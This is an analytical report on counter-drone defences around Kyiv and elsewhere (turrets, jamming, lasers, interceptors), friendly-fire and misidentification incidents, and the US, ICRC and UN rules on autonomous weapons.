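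Vivdych (2026) reports in *Dozens of Russian drones fell to gun turrets over Kyiv* the defence ministry's claim that turrets had shot down dozens of drones over the capital in a month. The ministry also credited turrets in a private project with more than 60 targets, but two weeks earlier it had given the same figure for all private teams, so the turrets' share is uncertain.

If "dozens" means between 24 and 99, Kyiv's 12 turrets averaged two to eight kills each. Ukraine stopped about 4,900 drones in October by the General Staff's count, so these turrets accounted for at most 2% of them. Ihnat had already said that the turrets were not the reason Ukraine was shooting down more jets, and that their share was low because there were still too few turrets (UNIAN, 2026).

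Even so, the turrets may be good value. One costs about $150,000 and can fire again the next night. If it shot down five drones a month for a year (an invented rate), each kill would cost $2,500 before ammunition and wages, compared with the earlier estimate of $3,500 for a Sting. The most important unknown is how many drones flew through the turrets' range and survived.

### Turrets on trucks, boats and robots

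Ukraine has also mounted these guns on vehicles and boats. In October an air defence brigade showed a Sky Sentinel on the back of a military vehicle, with a screen and control panel for the operator inside, according to the Bulgarian site Vesti.bg (2026). The same month, UA.News' *The Navy showed how the Sargan 3000 maritime drone took down* (2026) reported that a turret on an uncrewed boat had destroyed a Shahed.

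The 208th Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade says its ground robot shot down a jet-powered Shahed on 23 November. Katola reports the claim and shows a picture of the drone in the brigade's sight moments before the shot. It is unclear whether a soldier aimed the robot remotely or it aimed automatically, and the picture is consistent with both. Automatic aiming is possible on a ground robot. UA.News' *Ukrainian ground robot Droid shot down a Russian FPV drone* reports that another Ukrainian robot, the Droid TW-7.62, used automatic tracking when it shot down a small front-line attack drone with its machine gun.

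The robot's contribution that day was also small. Russia launched 60 jet-powered drones overnight, and Ukraine stopped 42 of them by 8 a.m., according to UNN's *Russia attacked Ukraine with 153 drones* (2026). One confirmed kill would show that a ground robot can hit a jet-powered drone, but not how often it can do so.

Wheels let the gun move but do not extend its range, so the robot, like a mobile fire group's truck, has to be in the right place beforehand. NV describes a RapidRanger crew that drove out to meet a group of Russian Banderol missiles, which then changed direction and went round the position. The crew could not follow them, even though its vehicle was faster than the robot and its weapon had a longer range.

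### The jamming dome over Kyiv

Kyiv also has an electronic "dome" that jams the radio links of remotely controlled Shaheds, according to the presidential adviser Beskrestnov, whose account Safronov (2026) relays in *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications*. Operators in Russia steer these drones and search for targets over a mesh network, in which each device can pass on signals for the others, so a message can take another route if one link fails. Ukraine's main makers of jamming equipment took part, and the antennas and other equipment went up at hundreds of places around the city within weeks.

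A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies the drone uses to receive signals. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so the signal from a jammer 2 kilometres from the drone arrives 625 times as strong as one from an equally powerful transmitter 50 kilometres away. If another Shahed 10 kilometres away relays the operator's signal, the jammer's advantage falls to 25 times. That is one reason to spread many jammers through the city instead of building a few powerful ones at its edge.

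The dome disrupts a drone's link to its operator without damaging the aircraft, so a Shahed that already has the coordinates of a power station can still fly there. If jamming also blocks satellite signals, it can use inertial navigation. But the operator can no longer look for a better target, dodge an interceptor or use a weapon on board. UNN reports that a Ukrainian crew shot down a Shahed carrying a shoulder-launched anti-aircraft missile, along with a camera and modem so that someone in Russia could fire it. Jamming could make that missile useless without affecting the rest of the drone.

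Beskrestnov says the dome forced Russia to pause, upgrade its Shaheds and look for other technical solutions. He advises the government that built the dome, and he gives no count of diverted drones. But the reaction is plausible, and one obvious solution would be a computer on the Shahed that recognises targets without an operator. The dome gives Russia the same reason to automate its attack drones that Russian jamming gives Ukraine to automate the last part of an interceptor's flight. Even a fixed defence that selects no targets could therefore encourage the other side to build drones that select targets autonomously.

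### Lasers and the seconds they need

Israel's Iron Beam is a longer-ranged fixed weapon, a laser of about 100 kilowatts that press reports usually say can reach up to 10 kilometres. The Israeli company Rafael delivered the first operational system to Israel's military in December 2025. Israel's defence ministry says Israeli forces had already used less powerful lasers to shoot down dozens of Hezbollah drones during the fighting with Lebanon in 2024. Those kills are good evidence that lasers work against slow drones in combat, but weaker evidence about the full-power system and weaker still about jets.

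Laser light arrives almost instantly, so the computer has no lead to calculate. It has to hold the beam on one spot until the drone's skin, fuel or warhead fails, which generally takes a few seconds. If burning through each drone takes five seconds and switching to the next takes two, the laser could destroy eight Geran-5s flying straight at it in the minute they take to cover the last 10 kilometres. It could destroy 27 of the slower Geran-2s over the same distance. These figures are optimistic because the beam spreads out and loses energy on the way, so distant targets take longer to destroy.

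A laser shot costs little more than the electricity it uses, and the laser does not run out of ammunition. But it can burn only one target at a time, so a large enough raid will saturate it. Cloud, fog and dust also scatter the light. This weakness is tolerable in Israel's dry climate but much worse in a Ukrainian winter, when an attacker could wait for low cloud.

### What a gun with a range of one kilometre can guard

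A weapon with range r protects a circle with an area of π × r², so halving the range quadruples the number of sites needed to cover a region. Sky Sentinel's developers keep its maximum range secret, and published estimates differ. Ihnat says the guns work at up to 1 kilometre in suitable weather, while ITC.ua gives 1.5 kilometres and Focus gives 2. Covering a region would take four times as many turrets with a range of 1 kilometre as with a range of 2.

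The table ignores gaps and overlaps, and takes the areas of Kyiv and Ukraine as 840 and 600,000 square kilometres.

| Weapon | Range or working radius | Area covered | Sites to cover Kyiv | Sites to cover Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turret (Ihnat) | 1 km | 3.1 km² | 267 | 191,000 |
| Turret (ITC.ua) | 1.5 km | 7.1 km² | 119 | 85,000 |
| Turret (Focus) | 2 km | 12.6 km² | 67 | 48,000 |
| RapidRanger | 6 km | 113 km² | 8 | 5,300 |
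| Iron Beam, in clear weather | 10 km | 314 km² | 3 | 1,900 |
| MaXon's interceptor | 30 km | 2,827 km² | 1 | 210 |

Each turret covers a circle, and the circles must overlap to leave no gaps, which raises the number of turrets needed by at least about 21%. With a range of 1 kilometre, covering Kyiv would take about 320 turrets and cost $48 million, which a capital city can afford. Covering all of Ukraine would take 230,000 turrets and cost about $35 billion, excluding crew pay.

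The higher a drone flies, the smaller the area a gun can cover. A gun that can hit a target 1 kilometre away covers a radius of only 800 metres against a drone flying at 600 metres, and it cannot hit one flying above 1,000. Rzeczpospolita reports that Geran-5s mostly fly at between 200 and 3,000 metres, so many of them are out of reach until they descend. Ihnat adds that a drone is much harder to hit once it has started its dive. The turret works best after the drone comes within range and before it dives, which may last only seconds.

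The developers estimate that a city needs 10 to 30 turrets. At the range Ihnat gives, 30 turrets would cover 94 square kilometres, or 11% of Kyiv, so the estimate makes sense only if the turrets guard selected sites. Beskrestnov describes them as protection for a warehouse, factory, bridge or substation, not a whole city.

Protecting even one substation takes several guns. Ihnat says that crews place the turrets on the approaches, not always at the site itself, and falling wreckage is a good reason to do so. A Geran-5 disabled at a height of 200 metres takes about six seconds to fall and could travel another kilometre forward, somewhat less with air resistance, so it is better to hit it at least a kilometre out. Six turrets in a ring, each 1 kilometre from the substation, would have any low-flying attacker under fire for at least 730 metres before it crossed the ring, or just over four seconds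 at a Geran-5's top speed. Six turrets cost $900,000, and 30 could protect five sites this way.

Fixed guns can also guard a bridge or an ammunition depot, because these sites are small, valuable and stationary. They cannot guard a power line hundreds of kilometres long, or the suburbs of every city within a Shahed's range. They are also a poor choice in residential areas, because an M2 bullet that misses can land several kilometres away. The mobile fire group north of Kyiv is allowed to shoot only in assigned sectors, to protect civilians and friendly aircraft, and a turret in the city needs similar limits.

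To protect the areas between guarded sites, defenders have to send interceptors or other aircraft to the drone. One MaXon launch site covers as much ground as 900 turrets, but its interceptors rely on radar tracks and take several minutes to reach a target, whereas a bullet takes a second and a half. Ihnat describes Ukraine's air defence as a mix of both, with aircraft hunting in zones along the drones' routes and shorter-range weapons around particular sites. The size of the area to be protected explains this division better than the degree of automation, because engineers are automating both the guns and the interceptors.

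Ukraine kept buying these guns while the raids grew and the interceptors improved, which is evidence against the view that mass attacks will turn air defences in general into mobile systems that pursue their targets. The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026), a paper on lessons from the turret, acknowledges its short range and trouble with bad weather, but recommends that the Army adopt similar cheap automated guns and build point defences that it can scale up. Scaling up would mean putting more guns at more sites.

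## Telling hostile drones from friendly and civil aircraft

A gun beside a substation has to identify only what flies nearby. An interceptor that flies out to meet its targets also comes across Ukrainian attack drones on their way to Russia, other interceptors, helicopters and birds, any of which it could attack by mistake. It meets more of them the farther it goes and the longer it stays out.

### How wrong attacks add up

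The average number of mistakes depends on two things:

expected wrong attacks = non-hostile objects examined × chance of taking each one for hostile

Suppose that recognition software mistakes 1% of non-hostile objects for Shaheds. (The numbers in this example are invented.) A group of interceptors on free patrol examines 200 such objects in a night and makes two wrong attacks on average. If the group instead flies to a confirmed radar track and examines only the five such objects near it, it makes one wrong attack every 20 nights on average.

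| | Free patrol | Near a confirmed radar track |
|---|---|---|
| Non-hostile objects examined | 200 | 5 |
| Expected wrong attacks | 2 | 0.05 |
| Chance of at least one wrong attack | 87% | 5% |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 32% | 95% |

The last row assumes that there is one real Shahed to find and that the software recognises it 95% of the time. On the free patrol, about two alarms in three are false, even though the software is as good as it is near the radar track. An operator who had to confirm each attack would see only about three alarms a night but would have to reject two of them.

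The average of 0.05 leaves out mistakes by the radar team. If the team wrongly confirms one track in 50 and the interceptor's camera does not reveal the mistake, the average rises to 0.07.

The 1% also has to be an error rate per object, not per image. At 30 images a second, a detector that makes errors on 1% of images has a 60% chance of making at least one in three seconds. Designers can reduce this risk by making the software wait for the same result over many images.

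The 87% and 60% figures depend on mistakes being independent, meaning that one does not make another more likely. The average of two wrong attacks holds even without independence, but it still depends on 1% being the right error rate for the objects the interceptors actually meet.

A friendly drone shaped like a Shahed can break both assumptions. Suppose four of the 200 objects are such drones, and they are the only ones the software can misidentify. On half the nights, depending on the weather, it mistakes all four for Shaheds, and on the other half it mistakes none. The average is still two wrong attacks a night, but each night now has either none or four. If the army starts flying 40 of these drones a night, the average rises to 20 without any change to the software.

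In the forest demonstration that Varenikova describes, SkyFall's software marked the company's own replica as a target, as intended. The test also shows that the software recognises a shape but cannot determine who owns the aircraft.

### Codes, corridors, shapes and people

Military aircraft can identify each other by radio, using a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). An aircraft or a ground radar sends a coded signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft sends back a coded reply. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, a former US fighter pilot says that pilots check for this reply first and, if none comes back, go to look at the aircraft. Even then, he says, a silent transponder is no reason to attack an aircraft that shows no hostile intent.

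A correct transponder reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is weak evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code. Transponders also add weight and cost to cheap drones, and a long-range attack drone that replied to identification signals over Russia might give away its position.

With a cued interceptor, the ground radar can request an aircraft's identification code before an operator assigns the track. An interceptor that searches alone would need to carry the equipment to do this itself or receive the result over a radio link.

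A flight corridor is an agreed route and time at which defenders hold their fire. Ukrainian drone operators sometimes arrange something similar by messaging neighbouring units, according to UNIAN's *Українські бійці в хаосі війни знищують власні дрони*, which relays a Business Insider report. The DELTA system also has a layer for tracking Ukrainian drones, which may reduce mistakes. Corridors fail when a message does not arrive or when jamming pushes a drone off its route. They are also harder to arrange if the defences roam, because a unit then has to warn every patrol that might cross its route, not only the crews stationed along it.

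Human confirmation helps most when the person and the software make different mistakes. A person who caught nine in ten of the software's mistakes would cut the average number on the free patrol from two to 0.2. But someone looking at the same small, blurred image may well make the same mistakes. In the Dutch flight tests described earlier, the interceptor chased a bird or another aircraft that the people on the ground had also mistaken for the target.

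### Ukrainian crews that shoot down Ukrainian drones

Beskrestnov, the presidential adviser, posted a video of an interceptor crew shooting down a Switchblade 600, an American attack drone on its way to strike Russian forces. The crew mistook it for a V2U, a Russian drone that looks very similar. In UNIAN's *"Дружественный огонь" ценой $300 тысяч*, he says the pilots were not to blame, because they have very little time to identify a target and their commanders often demand results.

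He adds that pilots sometimes shoot down Ukrainian long-range drones worth $300,000, about the price of 140 Stings. People regularly send him wreckage to study, and he recognises Ukrainian models in it. These mistakes are evidence that some friendly and hostile drones look alike on an interceptor's camera, which would be a problem for software too. Because human pilots made them, they don't show that autonomous interceptors are unsafe.

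Pilots also let Russian drones escape by mistake. Beskrestnov says they are afraid to shoot down unfamiliar drones in case these are expensive ones belonging to Ukraine's intelligence services, and some turn out to be Russian drones flying home. Direction of flight would not help pilots tell them apart, because a Russian reconnaissance drone going home and a Ukrainian attack drone going out both fly towards Russia. Beskrestnov expects friendly fire to get worse as Ukraine adds interceptors and pilots, though he gives no count. The formula also predicts this, since more interceptors examine more objects.

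Soldiers at the front sometimes shoot at any drone they see or jam everything. They also cut the cables of fibre-optic drones, and one soldier told Business Insider that everyone in his unit carried scissors for this. Mykyta Rozhkov of the Ukrainian manufacturer Frontline Robotics called friendly fire and friendly jamming one of the main causes of equipment losses on the front line. He still thought it might be better to shoot down something that looks like a drone and is flying at a soldier from less than 100 metres away.

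His advice makes sense if the cost of each mistake is taken into account. Leaving aside the price of the interceptor, attacking is worthwhile when:

chance that the object is hostile > F ÷ (F + D)

A single confidence threshold for all targets would be a poor design, because the confidence needed to attack depends on the value of what a mistake would destroy. Suppose a hostile drone that got through would do $1 million of damage (an invented figure). If the object might be a $2,000 Ukrainian drone, attacking is worthwhile when the chance that it is hostile is above 0.2%. For a $300,000 long-range drone, the threshold is 23%. For a helicopter worth $20 million (also invented), it is 95%, before counting the lives of the crew.

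### Two laser incidents in Texas

In February 2026, American crews near the Mexican border twice fired a LOCUST laser, made by the US company AeroVironment, at something they had misidentified.

In the first incident, near El Paso, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) staff fired a laser borrowed from the Army at what they thought was a drug cartel's drone. An unnamed official told NPR that the target now appeared to be a party balloon (Michigan Public, 2026). Fox News' *US military shot down party balloon near El Paso after suspecting drone* also reports a balloon, but says the military fired. DefenseScoop's *Customs and Border Protection personnel — not U.S. troops — used military laser* (2026) cites multiple sources saying that CBP staff fired, and most other accounts agree.

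What the laser hit is less certain. Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the laser did not hit a target. The Associated Press may have meant that it did not hit a drone. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, had blamed a cartel drone incursion and announced that the threat was over.

The laser was also a possible danger to airliners, because a beam can continue past its target. A crew could identify a drone correctly and still endanger an aircraft behind it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was still assessing the risk to other aircraft when CBP fired (Altman, 2026, *Airspace Closure Over Laser Weapon Use A Glaring Example*). The FAA closed the airspace over El Paso up to 18,000 feet for a planned 10 days but reopened it after about eight hours (Muntean, Skores and Dautrich, 2026, *Pentagon shoots down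 US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system*).

About two weeks later, the US military used a LOCUST laser to shoot down a small drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. The drone belonged to CBP, which had not told the Pentagon it would be flying there, according to CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas*. That article and Altman and Newdick's *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (2026) date the shot to Wednesday 25 February. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) gives Thursday, but that was probably the day lawmakers found out.

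The Pentagon, CBP and the FAA said in a joint statement that the military had acted against a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace. None of these accounts suggests that the laser selected either target by itself. The Fort Hancock mistake resulted mainly from a failure to share a flight plan, and an autonomous system without that plan could have made the same mistake.

In September, military officials told CBS News that they now coordinate regularly with the FAA. By then, lasers had shot down 11 drones in the Rio Grande Valley in less than two weeks, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*. Coordination with the FAA should help protect airliners, but it would not have saved the CBP drone unless CBP had also shared its plans with the military.

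### Three American fighters over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, at about 7 a.m. local time, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US command for the Middle East, calls the shootdown a mistake made during combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

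The suspected shooter is a human pilot in a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* relays a Wall Street Journal report in which a US official said the pilot had fired three missiles, one at each aircraft. The former fighter pilot thought the crews' survival pointed to heat-seeking missiles with small warheads, fired from behind. If so, the missiles steered themselves to targets the pilot had chosen.

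By late September, public information still did not fully explain the misidentification, according to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026). The former pilot said an F-15E is hard to confuse with an Iranian aircraft, and early reports did not establish whether the American transponders were on.

One possible cause is that Iranian jets were nearby. Three Iranian airmen said on state television in June that they had flown two F-5 fighters into Kuwait and caused the confusion (Binnie, 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*). They have an obvious reason to claim credit for the loss of three American fighters, but CENTCOM's mention of Iranian aircraft is consistent with their account.

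Kuwaiti forces were also tense because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba the day before. Radar had not detected it and no alarm had sounded, according to Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). This was a failure of detection rather than identification, but it may have made crews quicker to shoot the next morning.

Friendly fire accounted for three of the four F-15Es destroyed in the war by September, so even large aircraft with trained crews are at risk in a crowded sky. These losses don't show what an autonomous interceptor would have done, because that depends on how it selects targets. Software that attacked only slow, triangular, propeller-driven aircraft would probably have ignored an F-15E, but a missile that locks on to anything hotter than its background, as the Iranian 358 may do, could have attacked all three.

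### Decoys

A crew that shoots down a Gerbera decoy has correctly identified it as a Russian drone, so the shot is not a wrong attack under the formula, but the crew may have wasted an interceptor.

In the earlier saturation example, 20 crews could stop at most 32 drones in a raid of 100. If 40 of the 100 are decoys and the crews cannot tell which, about 13 of the 32 drones they stop will be decoys. The crews then stop 19 of the 60 strike drones, and 41 get past.

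Ignoring suspected decoys makes sense only when interceptors or crews are scarce. Suppose a crew is 99% sure that a drone is a decoy, but it would do $1 million of damage if it were a strike drone. Letting it go costs $10,000 on average, while shooting it down with a Sting costs about $3,500, based on the price and success rate used earlier. If the crew has interceptors to spare and no other target, it should attack. If another drone in range is more likely to be carrying a warhead, the crew should attack that one first.

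Software that could recognise decoys would therefore be most useful in the largest raids, for deciding which drones to attack first, but it would not protect friendly aircraft.

### Does closing the sky solve the problem?

Supporters of automation can argue that identification is much easier in the air than on the ground. A drone that attacks vehicles or people has to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and its mistakes can kill. Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights in February 2022, and a Shahed has nobody on board. If interceptors attack only drones in closed airspace, most mistakes will destroy a friendly drone rather than kill someone.

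This is a good argument about what the mistakes cost. It is weaker as an argument about how many there will be, because closing the sky removes civil aircraft, which are often the easiest to recognise. Suppose 150 of the 200 objects on the free patrol are civil aircraft, with an error rate of 0.2%, and the other 50 are friendly drones, with a rate of 3.4%. Together they produce the same two wrong attacks, but the civil aircraft account for only 0.3 of them. Closing the sky would remove three-quarters of the objects and only 15% of the mistakes. (These numbers are invented too, and a different mix would change the result.)

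At Fort Hancock, the laser hit a friendly drone even though the FAA had already restricted flights there. A restriction can even make such mistakes more likely if it leads crews to assume that anything flying is hostile. Crews who always assumed this would attack all 50 friendly drones.

Fighters and helicopters also fly over Ukraine during a raid, hunting the same Shaheds as the interceptor drones. A helicopter chasing a Shahed has to fly at about the same speed, so making interceptors ignore everything faster than a Shahed would protect the fighters but not the helicopters. Commanders can give helicopters and interceptors separate areas or altitudes, but then each has to leave some targets to the other.

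Countries at peace have a harder problem, because they cannot keep their skies closed. Poland, Romania and Lithuania have received or bought Merops, and airliners fly over all three. A Geran-5 detected 40 kilometres away arrives in four minutes, while an airliner flying at 800 kilometres an hour needs seven and a half minutes to cross 100 kilometres. Controllers in these countries would therefore have to start clearing the sky well before local radar detected the drone.

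The amount of sky they have to clear depends on whether the interceptor is cued to a target or has to search for one. A cued interceptor with a working radius of 30 kilometres might need a strip 30 kilometres long and 2 kilometres wide, or 60 square kilometres, for its eight-minute flight. One that searched the whole circle would need about 2,830 square kilometres for 70 minutes.

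## The rules on weapons that select their own targets

No treaty deals specifically with weapons that select their own targets, but international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to them as it does to any other weapon. Whoever uses the weapon must aim at military targets, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions against mistakes. Governments have argued for more than a decade about whether these rules are enough. The clearest rule for defensive weapons fits a gun like the Phalanx almost perfectly, but it is harder to apply to an interceptor that flies 30 kilometres from its launch site.

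### The Pentagon's directive

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is an internal policy that binds only US forces. It would apply to an American crew using Merops but not to a Ukrainian crew using MaXon's interceptor.

The directive may soon change. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the department 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but the government had published no new version by late September (谭, 2026, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*). Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that a rapid update could put US troops and allies at risk, and asked what Hegseth would do if the update cut back testing or human judgement.

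The 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). This includes operator-supervised weapons, which keep a human on the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may track them and steer itself to them, because the distinction depends on who chose the target.

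US policy does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, though people often cite the directive as requiring one. Designers have to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate" levels of human judgement over the use of force, which leaves a lot of room for argument about what is appropriate.

A group of the department's top officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and again before forces field them. Among other things, the officials check that the weapon will operate only within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will stop or request instructions if it cannot. The department can waive this review when the military need is urgent. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged it to limit these waivers.

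Some defensive weapons are exempt from the review. In the 2012 version, the Department of Defense allowed human-supervised weapons to select and engage targets other than people "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The weapon had to defend a manned installation or the manned platform carrying it. The 2023 version keeps an exemption for supervised weapons that attack equipment. Breaking Defense reports that the exemption now also covers weapons defending uncrewed vehicles.

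The rule included the word "saturation" ten years before Russia launched its first Shahed at Ukraine. American officials had therefore accepted that a large attack could be a reason to let a machine choose targets, provided it stayed close to what it was defending.

### Applying the directive to three weapons

A Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon, because nobody on the ship chooses which missile it fires at. It clearly qualifies for the exemption, since it defends a crewed ship against fast attacks and the crew can override it. A Sky Sentinel turret firing automatically beside an unstaffed substation would be less clearly exempt, because the rule for installations is written for staffed sites.

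The operator of MaXon's interceptor selects the target, so American officials would probably class the weapon as semi-autonomous, which would exempt it from senior review. That classification depends on the drone finding the aircraft the operator chose. Under the directive, weapons that lock on after launch count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker starts searching.

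The chance of that depends on how old the radar data are. Suppose 20 other aircraft (an invented number) are spread at random over the interceptor's 30-kilometre circle. If the last radar position is ten seconds old, the Shahed is within about 500 metres of it, and there is a 0.6% chance that at least one other aircraft is too. If jamming cuts the link and the position is a minute old, the distance grows to 3.1 kilometres and the chance to 19%. The operator made the same choice in both cases, but after a minute of jamming the software has to do much more of the selecting.

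The 2012 version required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not select new targets if communications failed. An interceptor that lost its link could continue towards the chosen Shahed or break off, but it could not pick another target.

A drone that patrols and chooses which Shahed to attack is autonomous. It meets the exemption's condition on targets because it attacks equipment, and the condition on operator supervision if a person can call it off. It is less clear whether its patrol counts as "local defense", because the exemption gives no distance. A drone circling directly above an air base probably qualifies, but one searching a 30-kilometre circle to protect a whole province probably does not. It would then need a senior review, which is an obstacle for its makers but not a ban.

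Whether the 2023 exemption applies also depends on what the interceptor is defending. The exemption would seem to cover an interceptor launched from an uncrewed boat if it selected a drone that was attacking the boat. It would be much harder to apply if the same interceptor selected a Shahed on its way to Odesa, even though the aircraft, software and type of target would be identical.

Classification can also depend on how forces use a weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. A commander could remove the human choice from such a weapon without changing any hardware, which is a good reason to review what the weapon can do as well as how its users currently operate it. CSIS discusses treating the whole chain that leads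 to a strike as a weapon system, which would cover a ground program that assigned MaXon's drones to radar tracks.

### What the Red Cross would allow

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot predict. Since 2021 it has also proposed limits on other autonomous weapons. These limits cover the type of target, the duration, area and scale of use, the situations in which forces may use the weapons, and human supervision, including the ability to switch the weapon off in time.

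The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks states to limit the targets of these weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships. The reasoning is that these remain military, whereas a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon. A Shahed is in effect a slow cruise missile, so it easily meets this limit. The ICRC's target rule would permit even a patrolling interceptor, if it really attacked only Shaheds.

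The target rule would not rule out crewed aircraft as targets, because a military helicopter is also a military objective by nature. The Iranian 358 would be harder to justify under the ban on unpredictable weapons if its user cannot know which warm object it will hit.

The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would cover any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". SkyFall's test software, which locked on to an employee posing as a soldier, would fall under the ban if the company removed the need for a pilot's final order. Defences that target only drones are easier to justify, but a software change can turn the same aircraft into a weapon the ICRC would ban.

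The limits on duration and area need to be considered together. The table uses figures from earlier examples and multiplies the area where each weapon might do damage by the time it is active. The result is a rough guide to how much the person who activates the weapon has to foresee, not a legal test.

| Weapon | Area | Time | Area × time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx on automatic | 95 km² | 24 hours | 2,280 km²-hours |
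| Interceptor sent at a chosen track | 60 km² | 8 minutes | 8 km²-hours |
| Interceptor that patrols and selects | 2,830 km² | 70 minutes | 3,300 km²-hours |

In one flight, the patrolling drone exposes more sky to a possible attack than the gun does in a day. Even this overstates the gun's coverage, because it assumes the full range of the rounds, and the gun engages targets much closer in. A limit on duration alone would restrict the gun more than the drone, because the gun may stay on watch for days and the drone's battery lasts just over an hour.

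Supervision is weakest when the operator has the least time to intervene. The operator of MaXon's interceptor has minutes to call it off while the link holds, which makes it easier to supervise than the gun that most navies already accept.

### The UN text before and after September

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision. The convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems spent 2024 to 2026 drafting the elements of a possible agreement.

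GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its draft of 18 December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. Despite the word "lethal", the description includes systems used only to destroy objects. It therefore covers a drone that destroys only other drones, as well as a combination of aircraft and ground software.

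The draft says states should control such weapons by measures that include:

- limiting the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements;
- preventing the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention;
- making sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it destroys or deactivates itself;
- keeping it within a defined perimeter and using it only against military objects.

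A cheap patrolling interceptor could meet many of these conditions. Its makers could program a perimeter into it, its battery limits how long it can operate, and its single warhead limits it to one successful attack per flight. But the draft sets no maximum size for the perimeter. A commander could draw it around a substation or around half of Ukraine, so the measure would restrict commanders little unless other rules made them justify the size.

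The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in early September 2026. In a machine transcript published by the United Nations, the chair said that the definition now depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had considered and rejected definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function. A Phalanx would therefore meet the definition even while its crew used the manual setting, and calling a weapon defensive would not exempt it.

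The chair also distinguished a group of targets that people have identified, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system selects what to attack. A weapon still meets the definition if a person chooses only the class. An operator who sends three interceptors at three Shaheds on the screen has chosen a specific group, but one who tells them to attack any Shahed in the area has left the interceptors to select targets within a class. For interceptors, this is the most important distinction, and it avoids the vague everyday meaning of "autonomous".

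The final report of the UN talks affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But Russia, the United States and others weakened the text, which no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability or ethical considerations. It also no longer requires people to review targets selected by AI, as IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports, citing The Washington Post.

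If requiring people to review targets had meant approving every target before each shot, a ship's crew could hardly have used the automatic setting on a Phalanx. But negotiators could have made an exception for close-in defence against missiles. Removing the requirement altogether also removes it for weapons whose operators have plenty of time to review targets. Dropping predictability seems even stranger, since navies have as much reason as campaigners to want their guns to behave as expected.

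Here is how the three weapons compare under the different rules:

| | Gun on automatic | Interceptor sent at a chosen track | Interceptor that patrols and selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class under the US directive | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
| US senior review | Exempt when defending a crewed ship or base | Not needed | Needed, unless the patrol counts as local defence |
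| ICRC limit on target type | Met if it fires only at missiles and military aircraft | Met if the operator chose a Shahed | Met only if the software recognises targets reliably |
| UN definition | Covered | Probably not covered, unless it can also select for itself | Covered |

### What the November conference decided

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended in the early hours of 21 November. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of a treaty, including 70 of the CCW's parties, a majority. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations.

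The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons within two years. An expert group will develop it and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

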